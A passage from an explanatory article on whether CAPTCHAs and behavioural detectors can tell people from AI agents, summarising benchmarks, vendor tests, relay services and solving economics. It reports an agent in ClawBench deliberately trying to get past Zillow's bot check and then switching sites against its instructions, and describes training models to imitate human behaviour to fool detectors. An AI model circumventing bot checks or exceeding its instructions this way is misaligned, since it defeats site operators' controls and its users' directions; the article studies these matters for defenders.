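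A site could make training harder by keeping its generator private, although the original definition of a CAPTCHA rules out relying on secret code. An attacker could presumably still ask a coding agent to write an imitation, since every visitor sees the puzzles and a coding agent wrote all 125 of TuringSpace's generators.

Switching to new types of puzzle, the other obvious response, seems to work quite well against specialised solvers. UI-Venus-2-9B and ReCAP-32B-Instruct, which their developers had trained on common CAPTCHAs, passed only 3.5% and 1.6% of TuringSpace. But training on spatial puzzles did carry over to other types. After that training, the small Qwen model improved from 56.4% to 73.6% on a set of conventional CAPTCHAs and from 26.9% to 36.9% on Open CaptchaWorld, although neither contains any of TuringSpace's puzzle types. A new type of puzzle also gives little protection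 against a model like GPT-6 Astra, which did well without practice.

So a site that relies on the gap lasting long enough can't treat machines' pass rate on a puzzle as fixed. The rate will rise when better general models come out, and it can also jump when somebody trains a model on that particular puzzle. People have the most reason to do that when a CAPTCHA is popular and guards valuable things.

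### A capable model stuck on a simple picture

There is also evidence on the other side. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on security exercises in which a configuration mistake had given its models access to the real internet. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and ran into a CAPTCHA. The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026).

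The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to the episode in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), which quotes a press account of the model trying to find the shape that doesn't match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly without settling on a conclusion, until the challenge expired and it had to start again. At one point it had trouble recognising that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian story whose title means "Anthropic finds that rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHA", adds that the same model had no trouble with an older kind of test, reading five characters from an image at once, while a check by the CAPTCHA service hCaptcha remained unfinished.

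Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had beaten all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like challenges, and concludes that it is hard to know what to believe. Both stories can be true. A model that passes three quarters of a varied set of puzzles fails the other quarter, and some of those failures will be on puzzles a child could do. One transcript of a failure shows that such puzzles exist, but not how common they are.

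TuringSpace offers a possible explanation for the repeated second-guessing. Ding and colleagues studied 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen models, whose full reasoning they could read. In most attempts, the models made the decisive mistake within the first two steps. They questioned it at least once in 89% of the attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%, and in 74% they reported seeing details that were not on the screen. In 58 attempts a model worked out the right solution, but in 36 of those it returned to its first, wrong belief. The analysis did not include Claude, but the press account describes similar behavior.

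These failures are useful to a defender. Claude Mythos 5 did eventually register its account, but a long delay can be as good as a refusal when tickets sell out in ten minutes. Still, a puzzle that defeats one model may be easy for another, or for a program that uses no AI model. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment at Bern University of Applied Sciences with puzzles in which the visitor rotates part of a photograph until it fits. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven out of ten and took 67 seconds. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each. A short script written by the researchers solved all ten, in 0.006 seconds apiece. A site operator who had tested the puzzle only on language models would have thought it much safer than it was.

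Odd weaknesses can also disappear from one model to the next. In the Bern experiment, models often described the right target but could not locate it precisely enough to click on it. In TuringSpace, the three strongest models never failed for this reason.

Because agents fail some kinds of puzzle more than others, CAPTCHAs also hinder some of the people who send agents more than others. A tout who runs thousands of attempts can find out which puzzles his program fails, then abandon those attempts or switch to a different program. Ada has only one agent and wants two seats, so she loses them if it gets stuck on picking the odd shape out.

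## Can behaviour reveal an agent that does not declare itself?

Many sites no longer show most visitors a puzzle, so an agent that is bad at puzzles may never have to solve one. In July 2025 a user of ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a browser, posted screenshots of it ticking a "Verify you are human" box from the internet company Cloudflare. The agent was converting a video for the user, and it wrote in its running commentary that the click was necessary to prove it wasn't a bot. Cloudflare's software then let it continue.

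Cloudflare was relying on other evidence from the visit besides the tick, and that evidence didn't give the agent away.

### From signals to a score

A behavioural test scores visitors partly on their actions, such as mouse movements, typing rhythm and response time. It also uses signals from the browser, device, network address or past account activity.

*Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, from Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, gives examples of behaviour that can reveal a bot. Bots often type at an unnaturally even pace and never correct mistakes. Their clicks can be perfectly precise, and their reaction times vary too little.

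If a site sets a strict threshold for the score, it flags more agents but also more people who use the site in an unusual way. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen person. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

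Tests of this kind are already more common than puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites for four well-known CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786. Two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle. The true numbers are probably higher, because sites usually put these tests on login and checkout pages.

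### Same answers, different clicks

Two visitors can give the same answer but reach it in different ways. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that difference is large enough to tell people from agents. The researchers compared 97 people recruited online with three AI models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model completed 50 runs on the same web pages the people used. It received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as the coordinates of a click, which a program carried out.

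The tests included two CAPTCHA formats. In one, the visitor picks matching pictures from a grid. In the other, a photograph is divided into tiles, and the visitor picks every one that contains part of a given object. People and agents did about equally well (p = 0.77). The p-value means that if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 77% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equally good, but a site that checked only the answers would have had no basis for telling them apart.

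Measures of the clicks themselves did reliably separate people from agents. These included how closely the clicks followed the order of the grid and how often they moved to a new row or column.

A CAPTCHA records only a little of how people behave, so the researchers used a wider set of 30 tasks, mostly standard experiments from cognitive psychology. Each has at most ten rounds and takes less than a minute, about as long as a CAPTCHA. For each task, they recorded one measure of success and several measures of how the participant approached it. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, the player draws cards from four decks with different risks, and the measures of approach include how often the player stays with a deck after a win and how often they leave it after a loss. In the Stroop task, the participant names the ink colour of a printed colour word, and one measure is how much accuracy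 drops when the word names a different colour.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' success was statistically indistinguishable from people's. On these tasks, a detector trained on success alone had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while one trained on the measures of process reached 0.88. The gap was smaller on the other 17 tasks, where success differed and the two detectors scored 0.80 and 0.87.

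The conditions somewhat favoured the detector. The models had instructions to give an answer but none to act like people. The 97 participants also came from a single recruitment service, so the study's baseline for normal human behaviour is narrow. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells behavioural detection, although they also ran the most demanding test of their approach.

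### Training agents to behave like people

Anyone who knows which behaviours a detector measures can train a model to imitate them. Rmus and colleagues tried this on three decision-making tasks that can be presented as text. They built a detector for these tasks and counted a session as fooling it when it gave the participant at least a 50% chance of being human.

The unmodified commercial models rarely fooled the detector. GPT-5 did so in 7.6% of sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments, fooled the detector in 44% of sessions without any training on it.

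The researchers then trained five open models of different sizes in two ways. One method taught a model to copy the choices that people made at each step. The other did the same but also penalised the model whenever its overall behaviour, such as its tendency to switch after a loss, departed from the human average. The table gives the average percentage of sessions that fooled the detector.

| Training method | Same task, main measures | Same task, measures held back from training | Different task |
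|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people's choices | 42 | 34 | 17 |
| Also matching overall patterns | 66 | 39 | 20 |

Matching the overall patterns worked well when the detector used the same measures that the model had trained on, and the largest model fooled it in 90.5% of sessions. That rate fell to 59% when the detector used other measures of the same task, and to 18% on a different task. The models had learned to reproduce particular statistics of human behaviour, and most of that skill did not carry over to new tasks.

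These results favour a defender who changes the tasks often and keeps the measures private. They also show how far behavioural tests have moved from the original CAPTCHA, which was meant to stay secure even when everyone knew how it worked. Secrecy also disadvantages honest visitors, because a person with a low score cannot find out what produced it.

As with puzzles, a program can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of fooling the detector, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of fooling it at least once, unless the site notices that the attempts are related.

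The published results don't include the share of real people the detector would classify as human at the same threshold, so it is hard to say how close 66% comes to full success. The three tasks were in text, so the trained models didn't have to imitate mouse movements or typing rhythm. Rmus and colleagues leave open whether training would work as well on an ordinary web page.

### Checking the route as well as the answer

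A site can build behavioural checks into the puzzle, so that a right answer counts only if the visitor reached it in an acceptable way. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", tested eight AI models on puzzles of this kind. The benchmark has ten families of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and grids of photographs.

When only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.0% of the time on average across the ten families, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%.

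Eight of the families also support checks on the action trace, the record of clicks, drags and changes on the page. The rules depend on the puzzle. When the visitor moves a slider, the trace must show a continuous drag with no sudden jumps. When the visitor clicks several icons in order, the clicks must not all fall in suspiciously similar positions relative to the icons' centres. When the visitor restores a scrambled picture, each swap must be a legal move. A visitor passes only if the answer is right and the trace satisfies the rules.

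On those eight families, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% when the trace counted, and GPT-5.4 fell from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, the highest score under the stricter rules.

Opus 4.6's average combines very different results across puzzles. It restored scrambled pictures correctly 96.5% of the time, but none of those solutions passed the trace check. On a puzzle where the player moves pieces to make a row of five, the trace check lowered its success rate only slightly, from 63.0% to 60.3%. This suggests that the checks mainly detect specific habits in how the agent handles a page, rather than a general difference between human and machine behaviour.

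The largest gap in Song and colleagues' evidence is that they report no test of people under the same checks. A site needs to know how many people would fail, and 23.8% for an agent could accompany a human pass rate of 98% or of 60%. Repeated mistakes, touchscreens, tremors, or assistive software that operates the page for a person might each produce a trace that the rules reject. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, so the results don't show what a commercial service would detect.

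Some of the numbers are noisy. GPT-5.4's pass rate on scrambled pictures rose from 36.5% to 50.3% when the trace check was added. An extra condition can't make a puzzle easier to pass, so the rise must come from differences between the two sets of runs. Noise of that size could not explain Opus 4.6's 64-point fall, but it is a reason not to read much into smaller differences.

Part of the fall probably has little to do with the model's intelligence. The model decides what to do, and separate software turns the decision into events in the browser. If that software carries out a drag in one jump, the trace looks wrong however well the model understood the puzzle. A developer could change that software without improving the model.

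### What commercial detectors flagged

In October 2026, Proof of Human published a comparison of commercial detectors, tested on three AI agents. Turnstile, the Cloudflare service behind boxes like the one ChatGPT Agent ticked, flagged none of the agents. hCaptcha flagged between 0% and 16% of runs, and reCAPTCHA v3 flagged between 72% and 100%.

Proof of Human tested its own product against its competitors' and chose the agents and tasks itself. It did not measure false positives, so a detector that flagged every visitor would have received the top score.

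Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, who both worked on Proof of Human, had earlier published the Roundtable benchmark, which had different results. It tested five detectors on 150 automated sessions each, in tasks such as signing up for an account and writing a product review. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of sessions. Roundtable's own product did best, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and Turnstile was among the weakest. A third of the sessions came from simple scripts and another third from browser automation tools, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch AI agents in particular.

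hCaptcha's good result there depended partly on what counted as detection. When hCaptcha responded to a suspicious visit by showing a puzzle, Roundtable recorded a detection unless the agent solved it. Many agents refused to try. Roundtable acknowledged that most could have solved the puzzles easily and described hCaptcha's result as an upper bound.

The company's findings on Google's service have also varied. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, which describes a trial with OpenAI's Operator agent, concluded that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents that use real browsers. The figure of 72 to 100% in the later comparison is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Google may have improved the service, or the agents may have run under different conditions.

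hCaptcha takes a more favourable view of its own tests. In a February 2026 post, hCaptcha (2026) described its CAPTCHAs as highly effective against bots and agents, and argued that they are useful even when some attackers get through, because they slow attacks down and make them more expensive. That may well be true of attacks in bulk. It is less relevant to a single agent that buys two tickets.

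*Broken Gates*, which first appeared in July 2026, is a useful check on these claims because the university researchers who wrote it had no detector of their own in the test. They set up login pages protected by hCaptcha, Turnstile and two versions of reCAPTCHA, and left them online for more than eight months so that the services could gather ordinary background traffic. They then sent agents to log in, usually 20 times for each combination.

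Ousat and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed the browser and account it used. They found that reCAPTCHA's verdict depended mainly on the state and history of the browser and account, and much less on how the agent typed or clicked. The same agent could score 0.1 out of 1 on reCAPTCHA v3 in one setting and 0.7 or more in another. Changing the AI model made no difference to the verdict. Four models differed in how often they completed the login form, but every completed login in an accepted setting scored at least 0.9.

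Turnstile, by contrast, was more sensitive to how an agent's software operated the browser, and some agents passed it without any changes.

This helps explain why the vendor's results vary so much. If reCAPTCHA's score depends largely on history, a detection rate of 72 to 100% applies only to the settings the tester used, and the same agents could be detected at a different rate in other settings.

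It also affects what the score means. Suppose Ada's agent works in the browser she has used for years, signed in to her usual account. The score may then reflect her past activity more than the agent's current behaviour, and the agent passes as human because of her history. Ada might get a worse score on a new computer, although Ousat and colleagues did not test people in that situation. Like a valid signature from Ada's key, the score does not show whether she or her agent is acting.

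A reputation of this kind can also be reused. Ousat and colleagues found that once an agent had a setup that reCAPTCHA v3 accepted, the system made further attempts no measurably harder. They recommend tying trust more firmly to a particular device or account, and checking both whether an account is genuine and whether software is operating it.

### Undeclared agents in online surveys

Researchers who run online surveys face the same problem as the ticket site, with even less evidence to use. They often pay participants they never meet. To exclude people who click at random, they include attention checks, such as a question that tells the reader to select a particular answer. An AI agent that reads every word can easily pass these checks.

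Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CogArena* that an agent can sign up for a study, pass its attention checks and give human-like answers, and that current detection methods don't catch it. They cite Westwood (2025) and their own study on mental health screening. Like a CAPTCHA, an attention check tests whether the respondent can follow an instruction, and researchers take success as a sign of a careful human.

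CogArena, published in October 2026, tests whether an agent's behaviour over a whole experiment would look human. Agents complete ten experiments in a browser, on topics such as memory, risk and moral judgement. Fernandez and colleagues ran four inexpensive models ten times on each experiment, for a total of 400 sessions. They then looked for signatures, which are patterns that human participants reliably produce in these experiments.

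Only 167 of the 400 agent sessions passed all the checks for completion. The others failed most often because the agent announced that it had finished while the experiment was still going. Failing to finish could suggest to a researcher that a participant is an agent, but people abandon surveys too, and a program that pressed random keys completed all of its sessions.

Like people, the agents preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas and cooperated after their opponent had cooperated, in every session where the researchers could test for these patterns. But they never matched people on two other tasks. They did not recognise previously seen pictures at a better rate than chance in any of 25 sessions. In 32 sessions, they never showed the human tendency to stay longer at a food source when the next one is harder to reach.

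Fernandez and colleagues divide the signatures into capacities, where good performance requires the human pattern, and biases or preferences, where it doesn't. Agents reproduced 31% of the capacities and 66% of the biases and preferences, which makes it hard to spot AI respondents by a lack of human preferences. For example, a survey that kept only participants with typical moral opinions would keep the agents and exclude some people.

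Speed is a more promising signal at present. Agents took up to about twelve times as long as people to respond, mainly because a model had to process a new screenshot before each action. But that delay depends on how quickly a company's servers run the model, so faster hardware would shrink the difference. A person who is interrupted is also slow.

CogArena's human baselines come from the original studies, and no people have completed its own versions of the experiments, so some of the differences may be due to changes in the implementation. The four models were also weak for their time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, had an average signature score of 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the four cheaper models, but the researchers ran it only once on each experiment, which is too few runs to show how large the improvement is.

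A survey researcher has more time than a ticket seller. The researcher can collect all the data, compare the sessions and discard the doubtful ones before publishing, while the seller has to decide as Ada waits. But if a detector flags older people or people who use assistive software more often than others, discarding the flagged sessions will make the sample less representative.

### How often a flag is right

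Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the visitors it flags if agents are rare. Suppose a ticket site gets 10,000 visits, and its detector catches 95% of AI agents and wrongly flags 2% of people.

If 500 of the visits come from agents, the detector flags 475 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,500 visits from people, or 190. So 475 of the 665 flags, or 71%, are correct.

If only 50 of the visits come from agents, the same detector flags 47 or 48 of them, along with 199 of the 9,950 visits from people. Only 19% of the flagged visits then come from agents.

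In general, if p is the share of visits that come from agents, s is the share of agents that the detector catches, and f is the share of people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, the false-positive rate f matters a great deal. Suppose the site with 50 agents switched to a detector that caught only half of them but wrongly flagged one person in a thousand. It would flag 25 agents and about 10 people, so 71% of its flags would be right. Detection rates without false-positive rates, such as those in the Proof of Human comparison, are therefore little help to a site deciding whom to turn away.

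The lower share of agents is probably more accurate for many sites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by the security company Human Security, based on more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025. Traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew enormously that year but remained a tiny percentage of the total. However, a popular ticket sale could attract many more agents than average.

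No site knows exactly how common agents are in its traffic. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count automated traffic only if it identifies itself or matches a known signature. Undeclared agents that a detector misses are counted as people. A site therefore can't measure how common agents are without a detector it already trusts, but it needs that figure to judge how far to trust the detector's flags.

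Some vendors claim false-positive rates far below 2%. In a review of bot-detection software, AIMultiple reports that DataDome publishes a rate of under 0.01%. If a detector with that rate also caught 95% of agents, about 98% of its flags would be right even with only 50 agents in 10,000 visits. However, DataDome explains the figure as fewer than one human seeing a challenge "per 10,000 served". If that means 10,000 challenges, the figure is the share of flags that are wrong rather than the share of people who are flagged. A detector could achieve that on a site full of crude scripts and still do badly on one where most visitors are human.

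The detector in the example is also much better than those in the process study. If people's and agents' scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.88 that flags 2% of people will catch only about 35% of agents. With 50 agents in 10,000 visits, about 8% of the visits it flags would be from agents. To catch 95% of agents at the same false-positive rate, a detector would need an AUC of about 0.996. Rmus and colleagues got 0.88 from single tasks lasting less than a minute, and a service that combines many signals over a longer visit could presumably do better.

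How much the detector's errors matter depends partly on how the site treats flagged visitors. It might ask them to solve a puzzle instead of refusing them. Suppose people pass the puzzle 94.1% of the time and agents 74.1% of the time, as people and GPT-6 Astra did in TuringSpace. Of the 199 people flagged in the second example, about 187 would get through and the site would turn away about 12. But about 35 of the 47 or 48 flagged agents would also get through.

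All these calculations count it as a success when the detector flags an agent that the seller would gladly serve, such as Ada's.

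## Being human is not the same as being the requester, or being welcome

Even a puzzle that every person passes and every machine fails would leave a ticket site with two problems. The person who solves the puzzle may not be the one buying the tickets, and the site may want to refuse some people and serve some machines.

### Paid relays

A relay passes a challenge to someone or something else to solve. Paid relays were already a mature business when Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied them as customers of eight services and workers for two. In a typical order, a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk sent each CAPTCHA image to a service that charged $2 per thousand. The service paid workers $1 per thousand to type the words, and the program entered their answers. The median reply took 14 seconds.

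Changing the puzzle did little to stop paid workers from solving CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 solving program with a 30% success rate would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than workers at 50 cents per thousand solved CAPTCHAs. Sites usually replaced their puzzles long before that, which made the program worthless, but the workers could learn the new puzzle.

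Relays also kept working after CAPTCHAs moved to behavioural tests, and Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues explain how in *C-FRAME*. When a visitor passes, the CAPTCHA service gives the visitor's browser a token, a short-lived string that shows the test was passed. The browser sends the token to the ticket site with the order, and the site asks the CAPTCHA service whether it is valid. In a relay, the tout's program submits a token issued to a worker's browser, and the worker never opens the ticket site. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) says this works because nothing ties the token to the device that received it.

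Nguyen and colleagues posed as workers on two of these services for 92 days in 2023 and recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites. About 60% concerned Twitter, mostly to create accounts. Ticket sites accounted for only 1,632 requests. Of these, about 90 were for a Brazilian ticket seller and arrived just as Taylor Swift tickets went on sale, and nearly 900 were for Rugby World Cup matches. The data cover only the jobs the two services offered the researchers, so they don't show the size of the whole trade.

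CAPTCHA-solving services are still cheap. Ousat and colleagues list seven current services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, the busiest of which has about 1.2 million users a month. In their tests, the services beat the puzzle-based defences every time but succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle.

A correct answer may not even show that a human was involved. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) compared five solving services and found that four advertised only human solvers and the fifth only AI. According to Rijo's *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026), one of the four, 2Captcha, now tries automated recognition first and uses people as a fallback.

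### When Ada solves the puzzle

An AI agent can also pass a puzzle to its own user. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks the user to take over, on a phone or computer, when it gets stuck, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to take over to log in to a site with a CAPTCHA. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a system built around such handovers, reports that the person needs 15 to 20 seconds on average.

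Suppose Ada's agent is buying tickets for her. It chooses two seats and fills in her details, and then the site shows it a CAPTCHA. Ada gets a message on her phone and picks out the buses in a grid of photographs, and the agent pays. Whether the requester passed the test depends on whether "requester" means Ada, who wants the tickets, or the agent, which sends the requests to the site. When Naor proposed that a site should check that a human was making the query, he had little reason to distinguish these two meanings.

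A seller probably cares more about who wants the tickets. In that sense Ada's pass is better evidence than a hired worker's, because it comes from the real customer. But the site receives the same kind of token in both cases, so it can't give Ada's extra weight.

When Ada solves the CAPTCHA, the seller also learns little about what she agreed to, because she may not have seen the seats or the price. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it makes a payment. That confirmation is much closer to what a seller would like to know, but it happens in Ada's chat, where the seller can't see it.

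*ThermoCAPTCHA* calls for tokens that work only on the device where the challenge was solved. This would make ordinary paid relays harder. It would not reveal that Ada had handed the browser back to her agent, because she solves the puzzle in the same remote browser that the agent uses to buy the tickets. A tout could presumably give a hired helper access to a remote browser in the same way.

### Agents that stop at the puzzle

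Some agents hand over a CAPTCHA because they can't solve it, and others because a developer has told them to. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, includes a sample instruction telling the agent never to attempt a CAPTCHA, "even if you are capable". The instruction isn't built into the model, and developers can copy, change or omit it. But it also tells the agent to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions", so a developer could read it as letting the agent solve the CAPTCHA once the user agrees.

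Refusals already complicated the TuringSpace and Roundtable tests. On a real site, a failed or abandoned puzzle could mean that the agent misread the picture, was instructed not to try, or couldn't reach its user by phone.

A CAPTCHA can stop an ordinary shopper's agent and admit a tout's, even when both use equally capable models. A company that sells shopping agents to the public has a reputation to protect and may well tell them not to solve CAPTCHAs, while a tout who runs his own agents will give them no such instruction.

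Some agents with legitimate tasks try to get past a bot check without stopping to ask. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday online tasks, describes a run in which an agent had to apply for a rental home through Zillow and met a page that blocked bots. The agent reasoned that the check existed to stop automated visitors, then tried to get past it anyway with simulated touches and clicks. When that failed, it went to a different rental site, against its instructions, and never submitted an application. The check worked as designed, but if a real home-seeker had sent the agent, Zillow would have lost an application.

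### Four visitors

Even if nobody could relay a puzzle, the site would still have to decide whom it wants to serve. The table shows what a perfect test for humans would do with four visitors to the ticket site.

| Visitor | Human? | Welcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, buying by hand | Yes | Yes | Admitted |
| A tout, buying by hand | Yes | No | Admitted |
| Ada's agent | No | Yes | Turned away |
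| A tout's fleet of agents | No | No | Turned away |

The test gives the right result for Ada and the fleet, and the wrong result for the other two. These mistakes mattered less when a tout working by hand could buy only a few tickets and hardly any fans had a program that could shop for them. More fans are getting such programs as companies sell agents to the public.

The "welcome" column reflects the seller's policy and could differ from site to site. A seller that wants customers to see its offers of parking and T-shirts might refuse even an honest agent. OpenAI accepts that each website decides whether to admit its cloud browser, and hCaptcha lets its customers choose whether to block, challenge or restrict agents. A site needs a way to recognise agents to apply such a policy, but knowing that a visitor is an agent doesn't determine whether it is welcome.

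Some customers use paid relays for honest purposes. Of the requests Nguyen and colleagues recorded, they classed about 2% as grey or benign. Most of these were attempts to download government data, but 19 were requests to remove personal data from people-search sites.

### What the site wants to protect

Whether being human is a useful stand-in for being welcome depends on what the site is trying to protect. For a popular concert, the seller wants to share out the tickets fairly, which means counting buyers and working out which are fans. If Ada's agent buys two tickets, as many are left for everyone else as if she had bought them herself. Nguyen and colleagues describe the US law against ticket bots, the BOTS Act of 2016, as prohibiting getting round a seller's security measures and reselling the tickets, so the law also depends on more than whether the buyer is human.

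Server load depends on how many requests arrive and how much work each one causes. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs collecting training data for AI models sometimes revisit a site's pages several times a day, and lists higher hosting fees among the costs of AI traffic. An agent that opens ten pages to buy two tickets puts roughly the same load on the server as a person who does the same. OpenAI has this problem too, and its *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* says it uses CAPTCHAs to limit bots and spam and keep its service fast.

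Site operators worried about load can address it more directly by requiring computation for each visit. Fayolle and colleagues describe proof-of-work systems, which make the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. The delay is small for one visit but adds up over a million. These systems don't test whether the visitor is human, so Ada's agent can pass if its browser can do the calculation.

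Sites also want accountability, meaning that somebody can answer for a fraudulent order or lose an account for breaking the rules. Knowing that some human solved a puzzle is almost no help with this, but a credential or an account record can help because it links the visit to someone the site can hold responsible.

Whether a visitor is human matters most for advertising. Motoyama and colleagues describe an implicit bargain behind free online services such as email, in which people see advertisements in exchange for the service. An agent that reads a page for Ada breaks that bargain even if it behaves perfectly. The advertiser needs a person to look at the page, but a CAPTCHA shows at most that a person looked at the puzzle. A worker paid to obtain a token for a news site never sees the advertisements there. Rijo likewise distinguishes a passed challenge from what the trade calls a valid ad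 impression.

Kevin Gosschalk, who founded the verification company Arkose Labs, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* that sites should try to prevent bad behaviour instead of working out whether traffic is human. That approach fits the four visitors better, but the seller's decision is still hard. An order for two seats looks the same whether it comes from a fan or is one of a tout's five hundred, so the seller has to find the connection between the tout's orders.

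### People whom the tests shut out

An imperfect test also turns away some welcome humans. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people took an average of 3.6 to 42.7 seconds to solve a CAPTCHA, depending on its type. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 85% on the types where the researchers compared them with bots.

Communications of the ACM reports that CAPTCHAs cause more trouble for people with sensory or cognitive impairments, and that many systems don't allow for slow responses or neurodivergent behaviour. Background scores can also block these people without showing them a puzzle.

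To limit the harm, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, added a criterion called Accessible Authentication to its accessibility guidelines in 2023, according to a guide to CAPTCHAs by the software company DYNO Mapper. Under this criterion, logging in should not depend on a mental test, such as solving a puzzle, unless the site offers another way in or help with the test. The less strict of its two versions makes an exception for recognising objects, so a CAPTCHA that asks users to pick out buses can still comply. The criterion covers only logging in, so it does not apply to a puzzle that appears when a guest tries to pay.

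Sites lose customers as well. United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* cites a case in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the site replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. Some of the extra sign-ups may have come from bots that the new system missed, so the 16-point increase is an upper limit on the share of visitors who were people put off by the CAPTCHA.

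AI agents could help some of these people. A blind customer might use one to operate a ticket site that works badly with her screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud. A test that blocks every agent would block her too, and an agent that follows Google's sample instruction would hand the CAPTCHA back to her, even though she may be unable to solve it. Motoyama and colleagues raised a similar point about paid relays, which could help people with impaired vision. They doubted that this would protect the services in court, especially as more sites offered audio puzzles.

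### The CAPTCHA as a cost

Defenders of CAPTCHAs have a good reply to most of this, which is that a CAPTCHA works by making bulk abuse more expensive and need not identify anyone. hCaptcha makes a similar argument and reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% when sites adopt its paid service.

Motoyama and colleagues had worked out the economics in 2010. Solving a CAPTCHA is worthwhile for an attacker only if

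n × v > c,

where n is the number of times the attacker can use each pass, v is the average profit per use, and c is the cost of the pass. They took from an earlier study of spam the estimate that each message brought in about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a pass cost $0.001, so a spammer had to send about 100 messages from each new email account to break even. If the email provider closed spam accounts after 50 messages, the spammer would lose money on every one. It wouldn't matter whether a person, a script or an AI agent had solved the puzzle.

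Ticket touts, by contrast, may easily be able to afford a CAPTCHA-solving service. Suppose a tout makes $50 on each ticket he resells and gets one ticket for every 100 CAPTCHAs he passes. According to Rijo, 2Captcha's highest advertised price for reCAPTCHA v2 is $2.99 per thousand, so 100 passes cost the tout about 30 cents. He would make a profit until the price reached 50 cents per pass, nearly 170 times as much.

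A harder puzzle may not raise the price enough to deter the tout. *COGNITION* (2025) found that AI models could solve weak types of CAPTCHA for less than 10 cents per success, and that hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. If a hard puzzle costs the tout a dollar per pass with an AI model, he loses money, but he can still pay a person to solve it for less. When one relay service in 2010 added a puzzle that took its workers a little over twice as long as usual, it doubled its price to $4 per thousand. If prices keep rising in proportion to solving time, a 20-second puzzle would have to take nearly an hour before it deterred the tout.

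Fans buying tickets have to solve the same CAPTCHA as touts. If a fan values her time at $18 an hour, the 20 seconds she spends solving it are worth 10 cents, more than 30 times what a tout pays to have one solved.

The reply therefore holds when each abusive act earns very little and the site limits how much anyone can do with one pass. Spam, fake accounts and comments on small blogs often fit this description. Motoyama and colleagues suggested adding a stronger, more annoying check, such as a code sent by text message, just before the attacker would break even. The reply is much weaker for scarce, valuable goods. If a tout's fleet cuts its attempts from 10,000 to 1,000 and still gets all 500 of the best seats, fans are no better off even though attack volume has fallen by 90%.

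It also changes what a CAPTCHA is for. If the puzzle is meant only to make bulk use harder, the site's operator has no reason to object when Ada's agent solves it to buy two seats.

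## Reverse CAPTCHAs: proving that one is an AI agent

Some website operators want to admit AI agents and keep people out. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, but people can read it. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI agent work on its owner's computer.

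Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to have founded a religion and started planning to overthrow humanity. Nobody could tell whether agents had really come up with the posts, so it was unclear how remarkable this was.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

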